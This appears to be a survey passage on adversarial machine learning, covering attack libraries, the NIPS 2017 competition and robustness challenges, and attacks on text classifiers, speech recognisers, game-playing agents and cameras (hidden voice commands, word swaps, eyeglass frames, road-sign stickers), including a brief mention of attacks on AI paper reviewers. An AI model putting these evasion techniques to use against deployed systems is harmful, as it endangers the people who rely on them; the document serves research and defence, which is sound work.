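IBM Research's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) also included defences, detectors and measures of robustness, because IBM wanted developers of real systems to use it. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018) listed eight attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v0.2.2* without grouping them. Their introduction explained white-box and black-box attacks and mentioned ZOO, which the library did not yet include.

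| | CleverHans v0.1 | Foolbox v0.8.0 | ART v0.2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 1 | 17 | 8 |
| Groups | None | Gradient-based, black-box | None |
| Norm | No documented setting | Mean squared or mean absolute change, or the user's own measure | A setting in some attacks, fixed in others |
| Target label | No documented setting | Part of the criterion | A setting in some attacks, fixed in others |
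| Size of the change | The user sets epsilon | The library looks for the smallest that works | The user sets epsilon in some attacks, while others minimise the change |

None of these versions included a poisoning attack, although code for such attacks existed. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists ALFASVMLib, a library from the University of Cagliari that attacks support vector machines by flipping the labels of training examples.

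The same name could also refer to different attacks. In CleverHans, the fast gradient sign method changed an image by a fixed epsilon. Foolbox's version searched for the smallest step that changed the label, and ART could do either. ART's basic iterative method targeted the model's least likely class, although the usual version accepts any wrong label. Foolbox's saliency-map attack changed one feature at a time, while the original changed two. A result was therefore reproducible only if the researcher also reported the library and its version, as the CleverHans and Foolbox developers requested.

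### What one call specified

To run the fast gradient method in ART, a user supplied images, a trained classifier and the range of valid input values. The other main settings defaulted to the L-infinity norm, an epsilon of 0.3 and no target label. For a targeted attack, the user also had to supply the target.

An epsilon of 0.3 is a common choice for MNIST digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. For photographs on the same scale, it allows a change of about 76 of the 255 brightness levels, nearly ten times the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, an epsilon of 0.3 is less than a third of one level, and the attack rarely has any effect. Nicolae and colleagues warned users to take the range of pixel values into account.

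An untargeted attack also needs a label to move away from. By default, ART used the model's own prediction and counted any change in it as a success. If the model had misclassified a cat as a dog, an attack that changed the prediction to "cat" counted as successful, even though the new prediction was correct.

The call had no setting for the attacker's motive, the difficulty of each change or whether the attacker knew about a defence. It limited the altered input only by epsilon and the range of valid values. This is enough for images, because any set of valid pixel values is an image. For a spam filter that counts words, the same function could produce a message containing a word 2.3 times, or remove the words that advertise the product. The call also had no setting for a rule like the one in Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors, which allowed the attacker only to add keywords.

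### The NIPS 2017 competition

Competitions used the same vocabulary in their rules. In 2017, Google Brain organised one for NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Its three tracks received 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018).

The organisers ran all the programs themselves on 5,000 secret images similar to those in ImageNet:

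1. They split the images into batches of 100 and gave each batch a random L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 brightness levels.
2. They ran every attack on every batch, with a limit of 500 seconds per batch, and cut back any change that exceeded the budget.
3. They ran every defence on all the resulting images, with the same time limit.

An untargeted attack earned a point whenever a defence gave a wrong label, and a targeted attack whenever a defence gave the chosen label. A defence earned a point for each correct label. If A is the set of attacks, N the number of images and y_k the correct label of image I_k, the score of a defence d was

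score(d) = (1 / |A|N) · Σ_a Σ_k [d(a(I_k)) = y_k]

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Attacks could not query the defences, so they had to rely on transfer.

A team from Tsinghua University called TsAIL won all three tracks. Its attack was an iterated fast gradient sign method with momentum, which means that each step follows a running total of the gradients so far:

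g_{t+1} = μ·g_t + ∇ₓJ / ‖∇ₓJ‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α·sign(g_{t+1})

The team argued that attacks that follow only the latest gradient tend to overfit to the model they use, so their examples transfer poorly to other models. In the untargeted track, it set μ to 1, took ten steps and attacked eight networks at once by averaging their logits.

TsAIL's defence used a network to estimate the perturbation and subtract it from the image. The team trained this denoiser so that a classifier's inner-layer outputs for the cleaned image would match those for the unperturbed original. According to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), the training images came from 14 kinds of attack, all with a perturbation budget of 16.

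The ranking used average scores, but Kurakin and colleagues later calculated each submission's score against its most difficult opponent too.

| | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Defence, 1st place | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| Defence, 24th place | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| Defence, best baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |
| Untargeted attack, 1st place | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Untargeted attack, 2nd place | 77.7% | 34.1% |
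| Untargeted attack, best baseline (fast gradient sign method) | 34.6% | 1.7% |
| Targeted attack, 1st place | 40.2% | 0% |

The defence with the best worst-case score ranked only 24th by average score. The average covered more than 100 attacks, so an attack that fooled a defence on every image lowered its score by less than one percentage point. Many were also targeted attacks, which rarely worked. A real attacker would choose the attack that works best, so the worst-case score is the better measure of security.

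The best baseline defence was at a disadvantage because other teams could run white-box attacks on it. Its designers had published the model after the first round, as they report in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017).

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) tested a new attack on the top three defences and three baseline models. The attack succeeded 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for TsAIL's attack. *CAAD 2018* (2018) describes a follow-on competition with the same three tracks, range of budgets and time limit.

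### Challenges with different access rules

Mądry and colleagues instead invited everyone to attack a single model. For the *mnist challenge* (2017), they published the network's design and training code but kept its weights secret. An attacker submitted an altered copy of the 10,000 MNIST test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers measured the network's accuracy on it. While the weights were secret, the best attack reduced accuracy to 92.76%.

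Madry and colleagues released the weights of their MNIST challenge network in October 2017 and started a white-box leaderboard in November. Their own strongest entry, projected gradient descent from 50 random starting points, reduced accuracy to 89.62%. By August 2021, the best submission had lowered it only to 88.00%, and the challenge closed the following year. This is good evidence that the network was robust to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. The *cifar10 challenge* (2017) followed the same plan, with the weights released in December 2017.

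Brendel, Rauber and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (2018) that the NIPS 2017 format had made defence too easy because attackers could not query the models. Their competition again had three tracks, but attackers could query a model up to 1,000 times per image and receive its label each time. The limit was still tight, since the Boundary Attack had needed more than a million queries.

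There was no perturbation budget. Attacks looked for the smallest L2 perturbation, and a model's score was

score(m) = median over images s of min over attacks a of d_a(s, m)

where d_a(s, m) is the length of the perturbation that attack a needed to fool model m on image s, and the attacks were the five best in the competition. If they needed lengths of 0.9, 1.2, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.1 for one image, only the 0.9 counted, so a defence could not make up for one strong attack by resisting many weak ones.

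The rules also required every model to be deterministic and to treat each image separately. This excluded randomised defences, such as the one that came second in 2017, and detectors that look for a series of similar queries.

| | What the attacker had | Limit on the change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS 2017 | No access to the submitted defences | L-infinity, 4 to 16 brightness levels | Average over all opponents |
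| MNIST challenge, first stage | Design and training code | L-infinity, 0.3 | Accuracy of one model |
| MNIST challenge, second stage | The weights as well | L-infinity, 0.3 | Accuracy of one model |
| Adversarial Vision Challenge | Labels for up to 1,000 queries per image | None, but smaller L2 changes scored better | Median L2 length |

*Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the second-placed targeted attack, reports that more than 60 teams took part in the 2018 challenge. It also reports that most of the winning models used versions of ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples from several other models, and that none used a denoiser. Fooling the first-placed defence, described in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), took perturbations 11.41% larger on average than fooling the runner-up. Denoisers may have done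 well in 2017 mainly because attacks could not query them, although the dataset and norm also changed between 2017 and 2018.

### Testing with a fixed list of attacks

Attack libraries made results much easier to reproduce. Rauber and colleagues noted in 2017 that the code for most attacks either was unavailable or worked with only one deep learning framework, and that different implementations of the same attack could not be compared directly. But libraries made it easy for defence designers to run every attack on a list and call a defence robust if it survived.

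The CleverHans maintainers gave inconsistent advice. In the first CleverHans report, they told users that high accuracy on its benchmark meant a robust model, and Goodfellow repeated this for "the best known attacks" in his 2018 talk *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. But in the same year, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that even a suite of attacks prepared in advance was not enough, because a new attack might work in a way the defender had not expected.

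Foolbox's developers recommended running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest perturbation found. This works only if the attacks fail for different reasons. Running several attacks that follow the same vanishing gradient adds little to running one. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues warned against using many nearly identical attacks. They also called their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient" and said that following it blindly would probably do harm.

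One response to those guidelines was AutoAttack, a better list of attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its varied attacks, fixed settings and automatic checks that each attack has run for long enough. One of its four attacks, the Square Attack, needs no gradients. Fixed settings stop designers from weakening the test by accident, but they also mean that nobody has adapted the attacks to the defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) instead developed separate attacks for thirteen defences, starting from a search of each defence's paper for possible weaknesses.

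Some designers still test their defences against weak sets of attacks. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines a defence called Sabre, whose designers had used several nearly identical attacks but no adaptive or gradient-free ones. Sabre had scored higher against 100 steps of projected gradient descent than against one step of the fast gradient sign method, a sign that the longer attack was not working. Correcting one line of the code broke the defence.

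### The libraries in 2026

ART is the only one of the three original libraries still actively maintained. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, examined 28 tools on 21 January 2026 and counted a tool as active if its main code had changed in the previous 180 days. Only five qualified: ART, SecML-Torch, SecML-Malware, LLMart and ASTRA-RL. Foolbox last changed in 2024 and CleverHans in 2023, although both may still work. CleverHans had more GitHub stars than any other tool in the study.

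ART now has 74 attacks, Foolbox 55 and CleverHans 18. ART joined a Linux Foundation programme in 2020, which may have helped it outlast the others. In 2018 all its attacks were in one module, but the fast gradient method is now in a module called "evasion", a term taken from the security researchers' taxonomy. Across the 28 tools, Owotogbe and colleagues found attacks that poison training data, plant backdoors or copy a model, but 89.1% of the attacks were evasion attacks.

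## Applying the image vocabulary to text, speech and reinforcement learning

Limiting the change to each input value to epsilon suits images, because every pixel can change slightly and a person still sees the same picture. From 2016, researchers applied the same ideas to text, speech and agents that play games. In each field, they had to decide what the attacker changes, how to measure the change and what must stay the same for a person.

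### Adding a sentence

A text classifier reads a series of tokens, which may be characters or words, each drawn from a fixed list. An attacker therefore can't change a token by a tiny amount, the way a pixel's brightness can be raised from 100 to 101. Networks convert each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that an attacker could change slightly, but the result usually doesn't match any word, so nobody could type it. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues also pointed out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) that a reader can see every replaced word, whereas thousands of tiny pixel changes can go unnoticed.

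Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, got around this by leaving the original text alone and adding a sentence to it. They attacked models that answer questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia:

1. Change the question so that it asks about something else. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
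2. Choose a false answer of the same type as the true one, such as "Central Park".
3. Turn the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Pay people online to correct the grammar and reject any sentence that contradicts the true answer.
5. Try each remaining sentence at the end of the paragraph and keep the one that produces the model's worst answer.

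Jia and Liang (2017) tested reading comprehension models by adding a distracting sentence to each passage. They scored answers with F1, which measures the overlap in words between the model's answer and the correct one. The average F1 of sixteen published models fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. When they chose the sentence at random from those that human reviewers had approved, without querying the model, the average still fell to 46.6%. Another version added strings of words without regard for grammar and cut the average of four models from 75.7% to 6.7%.

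People scored 92.6% on the original paragraphs and 89.2% with a random added sentence. Their score fell to 79.5% on the sentences chosen to fool the models, but Jia and Liang attributed much of this drop to the selection, because each question could have up to five versions and taking the worst result counts people's ordinary mistakes against them.

This attack exploits the opposite weakness to the one in image classifiers, which are oversensitive and change their answers when nothing meaningful has changed. Jia and Liang called the reading models "overstable" because they treated a sentence about NBC as if it answered a question about ABC. A norm is not much help here, since an added sentence is a large change by any count but leaves the correct answer the same.

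### Swapping characters and words

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, stayed closer to the image attacks. Their method represents each character as a row of zeros with a single 1 that marks its place in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b moves the 1, which is a jump and not a small step, but the gradient of the loss J can still estimate the effect:

change in J ≈ ∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a

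The attack uses a single gradient calculation to rank every possible swap at every position, then searches for a combination of swaps that works well. In one news item, replacing "mood" with "mooP" changed the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

The number of character swaps is an L0 distance, so this norm applied directly to text. The attacker could change up to 10% of the characters and on average had to change 4.18% to get a wrong label with at least 50% confidence. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the result was not a word in the model's vocabulary, so most changes looked like typing errors. The median accuracy of human readers fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

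Swapping whole words is riskier because it can change the meaning of the text. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes only one word, an L0 distance of one, but the classifier should change its label. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and did not replace common function words. With these rules and at most two swaps, the attack worked on only 41 reviews, or 2% of those the model had classified correctly.

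### One sentence under attack

Alzantot and colleagues had much more success with synonyms, partly because they let the attacker change up to 20% of the words in a review. Their attacker sees the model's confidence scores but not its parameters. One of their examples is a negative review that begins "This movie had terrible acting". The attack alters it as follows:

1. Pick a word at random, such as "terrible", favouring words with many synonyms.
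2. Find up to eight words with nearby embeddings. Ordinary embeddings often place "good" near "bad", because the two occur in similar contexts, so the attack uses embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together.
3. Keep the four that best fit the surrounding words, according to a language model.
4. Insert the one that most raises the probability of the label "positive".

The attack makes 60 altered versions of the review this way. It then combines the most promising ones, alters the results again and repeats for up to 20 rounds. In the final version, the film had "horrific" acting, a "horrific" plot and a "horrifying" choice of actors. These and two other swaps changed the classifier's output from 78.0% negative to 59.8% positive.

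The same word shows why edit distance does not measure a change in meaning. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another.

| Replacement for "terrible" | Characters edited | Words changed | Effect on the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| terible | 1 | 1 | Same meaning, misspelt |
| terrific | 3 | 1 | Opposite meaning |
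| horrific | 5 | 1 | Nearly the same meaning |

A limit of four edits would allow the replacement that reverses the review's meaning but forbid the one that preserves it. Counting words doesn't distinguish the two replacements either.

The attack succeeded on 97% of reviews and changed 14.7% of their words on average. On a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, it succeeded 70% of the time. The sentence it could alter in that task averaged only nine words.

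Alzantot and colleagues then asked 20 volunteers to label 100 of the altered reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original sentiment. This is good evidence that the classifier was making the mistake. The volunteers also compared each altered review with its original on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average was 2.23, which is close to the middle of the scale, though Alzantot and colleagues described the difference as small. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) warns against such ratings because people may call two sentences similar when only a few words differ, even if those words change the meaning.

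### How text attacks are constrained now

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* replaces the single perturbation budget with four kinds of constraint. As *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) explains, the new text must keep the original meaning, add no grammatical errors, share enough characters with the original and not look suspicious in context. A Shakespearean synonym in a modern academic paper, for example, would violate the last constraint.

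*TextAttack* (2020), which describes a software library of attacks on language models, lists separate settings for the synonym attack, whereas an image attack would need only a norm and an epsilon. The settings include the share of words changed, the distance between embeddings, the fit with the surrounding text and the words that the attacker must not change.

Later work has added more constraints. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) score each altered text by its similarity to the original, the share of words changed, new grammatical errors and perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns the text a low probability. They combine these scores in a weighted sum, so which adversarial text ranks best depends partly on the weights. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) sets fixed limits instead. In its attacks on AI systems that review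 scientific papers, the altered abstract may have at most 1.2 times the original's perplexity and must score at least 0.85 on BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

A minimum similarity score can allow extensive rewriting. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports that two attacks that replaced individual words had modification rates of about 7% to 14% and BERTScores above 0.98. An attack that rewrote the style of whole sentences had a modification rate of over 130% but scored 0.8558, which would just pass a minimum of 0.85.

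Automatic scores can also fail to detect changes in meaning. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic measures, but human judges found that only 7% of its samples kept their meaning, while 63% changed meaning and 30% were nonsense. The attack replaced words with others that fitted the context, sometimes antonyms. The judges saw samples from only one dataset, nearly all aimed at one hardened model, so the failure rate may be lower elsewhere.

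Some researchers have returned to character edits for this reason. In *Robustness in Both Domains*, Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) cite a word-level attack that changed the meaning of 56.5% of its sentences. They trained text encoders against attacks that edit a single character and may not create a new English word. This raised accuracy on a news dataset under one-character attacks from 44.5% to 63.3%. The one-character limit works much like epsilon, but it needs the rule against new words to protect the meaning.

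To prove robustness, researchers can replace the norm limit with a list of permitted texts. *S-GBT* (2026) gives each word a set of synonyms within a fixed distance in embedding space and aims to show that no combination of them changes the label. A 20-word sentence with eight synonyms per word has 9²⁰, or about 10¹⁹, combinations, so a defender cannot test them one by one. The value of such a proof depends on the synonym sets, since a listed word may mean something different in that sentence.

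### Hidden voice commands

Sound is easier to alter than text because a recording is a series of numbers, called samples, and each can change slightly. But in *Hidden Voice Commands*, this group's first well-known attack on speech recognition, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) made new sounds instead of altering an ordinary recording. A device would recognise these sounds as commands, while people would hear them as noise. Like fooling images, they have no original from which to measure a perturbation.

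In the black-box version, the attacker reduces a spoken command to the kind of acoustic features that speech recognisers typically use, then turns them back into sound. This removes much of what people rely on to understand speech. The attacker tries different settings until the device accepts the result but a person can't understand it.

Carlini and colleagues played three such commands to two phones from about three metres away. The table gives the share of attempts that the phones and human listeners understood.

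| Command | Phones, normal | Phones, disguised | People, normal | People, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

The last command failed as a disguise. The researchers had thought it was unintelligible, but they already knew what it said.

The white-box version targeted CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose parameters the attacker knew. It searched for sounds that Sphinx would match to the right phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, and made each phoneme much shorter than in normal speech. When a loudspeaker half a metre away played one such command, Sphinx recognised it in 82 of 100 attempts. Human listeners gave the right meaning in 1 of 377 transcriptions. The command took 32 hours to create, because the search had to play and record candidate sounds to correct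 for the loudspeaker's distortion.

### A quiet change to ordinary speech

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, brought the image formulation to speech. Their attack adds a quiet perturbation δ to a recording x so that DeepSpeech, a neural network that transcribes speech, outputs a phrase of the attacker's choice. They measured loudness in decibels and compared the perturbation with the recording:

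dB(x) = max_i 20·log₁₀|x_i|

dB_x(δ) = dB(δ) − dB(x)

This is an L-infinity measure because it uses the maximum, but it is scaled relative to the loudest sample in the recording. The average of −31 dB means that the perturbation's peak was 10^(−31/20), or about 2.8%, of the recording's peak.

A transcription is harder to target than an image label. DeepSpeech gives probabilities for every character in each of 50 frames per second, then merges repeated characters and removes blanks. Many sequences of frames therefore produce the same phrase. If π is one such sequence and y_i(π_i) is the probability of its character in frame i, the loss for a target phrase is

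loss = −log Σ_π Π_i y_i(π_i)

Carlini and Wagner minimised this loss together with the size of the perturbation. They tested 100 recordings with ten random target phrases each, and every attempt produced a transcription that matched the target exactly. They also made five-second clips of classical music transcribe as speech, with an average distortion of −20 dB, and made speech transcribe as silence, with a distortion of less than −45 dB.

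A single step of the fast gradient sign method could produce a wrong transcription, but not one the attacker had chosen. Carlini and Wagner took this as preliminary evidence that the linear explanation of adversarial examples does not hold for audio. They had little interest in untargeted attacks, because turning "sentence" into "sentense" counts as an error but gains the attacker almost nothing.

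The attack required access to DeepSpeech's parameters and fed the altered file directly to the network. The perturbations stopped working when played through a speaker and recorded by a microphone, so Carlini and Wagner considered the real-world threat limited. The hidden commands of 2016 had worked over the air, but they did not have to sound like an innocent recording.

The decibel measure also ignores where in the recording the noise occurs. A faint hiss may be inaudible under a loud word but obvious in a pause. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, wrote that people could easily identify the existing perturbations. Their method used auditory masking, the tendency of one sound to hide another, and they checked the result with human listeners. The attack still produced every target sentence. In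 separate tests, they made perturbations that survived simulated room effects. This was progress towards an over-the-air attack, but they did not demonstrate one.

Some attacks that added faint noise to an ordinary recording worked without access to the model's parameters. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) used such a black-box attack on a speech-clip classifier. They changed only the least significant bits of some audio samples in each clip, and the model gave their chosen label 87% of the time.

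### Altering what an agent sees

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it receives an observation, takes an action and may get a reward. A function called the policy chooses the action, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over an episode, such as one game.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents that played four Atari games from screen pixels, applying the fast gradient sign method to every frame. A frame has no correct label, so they treated the policy's preferred action as correct and pushed the policy away from it.

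With an L-infinity budget of 0.001, the attack often cut the agent's score by half or more. That budget is about a quarter of one brightness step, so saving the frames in an ordinary image format would erase the change. An L1 budget let the attacker change a few pixels by a large amount. In Pong, the best L1 perturbation drew a fake ball below the real one. The change was small as measured by the L1 norm, but a person could see it and might be fooled too.

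Perturbations also transferred between policies, including those trained with different learning algorithms, though they did less damage than perturbations computed from the target's own gradients. The terms "white-box", "black-box" and "transfer" therefore meant much the same in reinforcement learning as in image classification.

### Lost reward instead of wrong labels

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) explained in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* why "misclassification" fits agents poorly. Any wrong label makes an attack on a classifier successful, but changing an agent's action matters only if it reduces the agent's reward. An attack that changes one crucial action is therefore more effective than one that changes 100 harmless ones. In Pong, for example, moving the paddle the wrong way does no harm when the ball is on the far side of the screen, but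 doing so just before the ball arrives loses a point.

Lin and colleagues wrote the attacker's problem as a choice of both perturbations and moments. If s_t is the observation at step t, δ_t is the perturbation and b_t is 1 when the attacker acts and 0 otherwise, the attacker solves

minimise R(s₁ + b₁δ₁, …, s_L + b_Lδ_L) subject to Σ b_t ≤ Γ

Here R is the expected total reward and Γ limits how many steps the attacker may alter. This limit is separate from the norm, which applies to each frame.

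The exact problem is too hard to solve, so they used a simple rule. For a policy that gives action a the probability π(s_t, a), they calculated

c(s_t) = max_a π(s_t, a) − min_a π(s_t, a)

and attacked only when c exceeded a threshold. Suppose the probabilities of moving up, staying still and moving down are 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. The gap is 0.03, which suggests that the choice hardly matters. If they are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the gap is 0.88, and the attacker uses the Carlini–Wagner method to make the policy choose the least likely action.

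Across five Atari games, attacking about 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking every step. The attack assumes that a moment is important when the agent strongly prefers one action, and that the agent's least preferred action is the most harmful. Both assumptions are plausible for a well-trained policy, but neither is guaranteed.

Their second attack, the "enchanting attack", lures the agent to a chosen state:

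1. Train a model to predict future frames from the current frame and a series of actions.
2. Search for actions that should lead to the chosen state.
3. Alter the current frame so that the agent takes the first of these actions.
4. Observe what happens, plan again and repeat.

In three of the five games, the attack brought the agent close to the chosen state more than 70% of the time when the target was fewer than 40 steps away. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the future harder to predict. The attack is targeted at two levels, because the attacker needs a particular action at each step to bring the agent to a particular state later.

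### Adversarial policies

The attacks on Atari agents assume that the attacker can edit the agent's observations. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, considered this unrealistic in many settings. For example, a pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving, but cannot add noise to selected pixels. The attacker in their paper controls only an opponent in the same environment, and can watch the victim agent's actions but cannot access its parameters.

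"Adversarial Policies: Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning" describes opponents trained against fixed victims in simulated contests between robots. In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversarial blocker had trained for less than 3% as many steps as the runner.

Gleave and colleagues tested why the adversarial blocker won by replacing its position in the runner's observations with a fixed value. The runner then won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning through what the runner observed rather than by physically stopping it. Blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of the time, so unusual behaviour alone was not enough. Further training protected the runner against that adversarial blocker, but repeating the attack produced a new blocker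 that worked.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) used the approach against KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person. Their adversary did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of games by leading KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the strategy and use it without a computer. In Go there is nothing to perturb, because every move is legal and visible. The rules of the game limit what the attacker may do, as the norm does in image attacks.

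### Which terms needed new definitions

The terms for access changed least because they describe what the attacker knows about the model, not what the input looks like. Text researchers use different names, though. Guo and colleagues call score-based black-box attacks "soft-label" and decision-based ones "hard-label", and they count queries as image researchers do.

Terms for goals and sizes depended much more on the field:

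| | Text | Speech | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the attacker changes** | Characters, words or whole sentences | Sound samples | Pixels in the agent's view, or an opponent's actions |
| **Limit on the change** | Number of edits, plus tests of meaning and fluency | Loudness relative to the recording, later audibility | A norm for each frame and a limit on the number of frames, or the rules of the game |
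| **What must stay the same** | The correct label or answer | What a listener hears | The actual situation in the game, when the attacker alters only the view |
| **Untargeted success** | Any wrong label or answer | Any transcription error, which is rarely useful | Less reward |
| **Targeted success** | A chosen label | A chosen phrase | A chosen action or later state |

"Perturbation" has no clear meaning for a hidden voice command made from scratch or for an opponent's move, since neither alters an original input. Gleave and colleagues therefore used the broader definition of an adversarial example, which depends on the attacker's intent rather than on similarity to an original input.

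## Objections to norm bounds and the case for unrestricted attacks

Norm limits are also a poor fit for some attacks on image classifiers. An attacker who can't edit the image file has to change what the camera sees, for example with a sticker or a pair of glasses. These changes are often large, and the pixels they affect depend on where the camera is. From 2016, such attacks led some researchers to ask whether norms measure what people notice and whether a real attacker would stay within norm limits.

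### Attacks on what the camera sees

In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio tested whether small perturbations still work outside a computer. They made adversarial images with the fast gradient sign method and two iterated versions of it, printed them, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to the ImageNet network Inception-v3. It misclassified a large fraction of them. The prints also fooled a phone app whose model the researchers had not targeted. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, adds that the prints seem to work only in limited settings, such as directly in front of the camera with little change in light, distance or angle.

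*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroyed ordinary perturbations of 2 to 16 brightness levels, and the network classified the photographed prints correctly. A modified attack often reduced accuracy to zero. It calculated the loss from the photograph and passed the gradient back as if printing had changed nothing, much as Athalye and colleagues did with defences that round pixel values. The experiment used only six images, but it suggests that small perturbations survive printing reliably only if the attack is designed for it.

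In *Accessorize to a crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) printed patterned eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade a face recognition system or pass as someone else. According to Boing Boing (2016), a white man wearing one pair passed as the actress Milla Jovovich with 87.87% accuracy, and the researchers used about 40 images of each person to make the glasses. Anyone can see the frames, but the attacker only needs bystanders to take them for ordinary glasses. The pixels the frames cover may change by any amount, so a small L-infinity limit would rule the attack out.

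In 2017, Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues attacked road signs with visible changes, such as stickers on a stop sign, designed to work from different distances and angles. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports high success rates in drive-by tests. Lu and colleagues had argued earlier that such attacks were no concern for self-driving cars, because conditions change constantly as a car moves. The drive-by tests show that movement alone does not reliably prevent these attacks, but they don't settle the dispute, because they used a classifier, which only has to name a sign. Lu and colleagues were writing about object detectors, which also have to find the sign in the scene.

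Two other attacks from 2017 also had to work from many positions. Brown, Mané and colleagues made the adversarial patch, a printable sticker that makes a classifier mislabel an object when placed beside it. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a classifier label it a rifle. They found the pattern by averaging over many simulated viewpoints, the method that Athalye later used against randomised defences. The pattern is fixed, but it changes different pixels in every photograph, so no single pixel perturbation describes it.

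Engstrom, Tran and colleagues showed in the same year that an attacker may not need a pattern. They rotated and shifted ordinary images slightly until they found a position that the network got wrong. The network classified a tilted dog as a "cat" and a tilted horse as a "truck". Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, compared these 32-by-32-pixel images with the originals. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The usual L-infinity bound for such images is 0.031.

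*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained to resist L-infinity attacks, which make small changes to pixels, still fail on small rotations and shifts. It takes the view that no single, easily defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough.

### What people notice

A norm bound can fail as a measure of similarity by excluding images that look the same as the original or including images that look different.

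Rotations are an example of the first failure. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives an even simpler one, shifting the whole image sideways by one pixel. Most people would hardly notice, but for most images the change is large in any Lp norm. The extreme case is an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. The shift turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, which is the largest possible change in L0, L2 and L-infinity.

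To illustrate the second failure, Gilmer and colleagues reproduced images that are all the same L2 distance from one photograph, though some look almost identical to it and others look badly distorted. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter tested for this failure by asking 399 people to label 25 images each, choosing from ten possible answers. Different groups saw different versions of the same images. If one group names the object correctly and another names something else, the two versions can't look alike.

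Each norm had three groups. One saw the originals, another saw ordinary adversarial examples, and the third saw images that the researchers had designed to mislead people as well as the network. These images were about as close to the originals as the ordinary adversarial examples were. The table gives the share of answers that matched the correct label.

| Norm and dataset | Typical size of the change | Originals | Ordinary adversarial examples | Designed to mislead people too |
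|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

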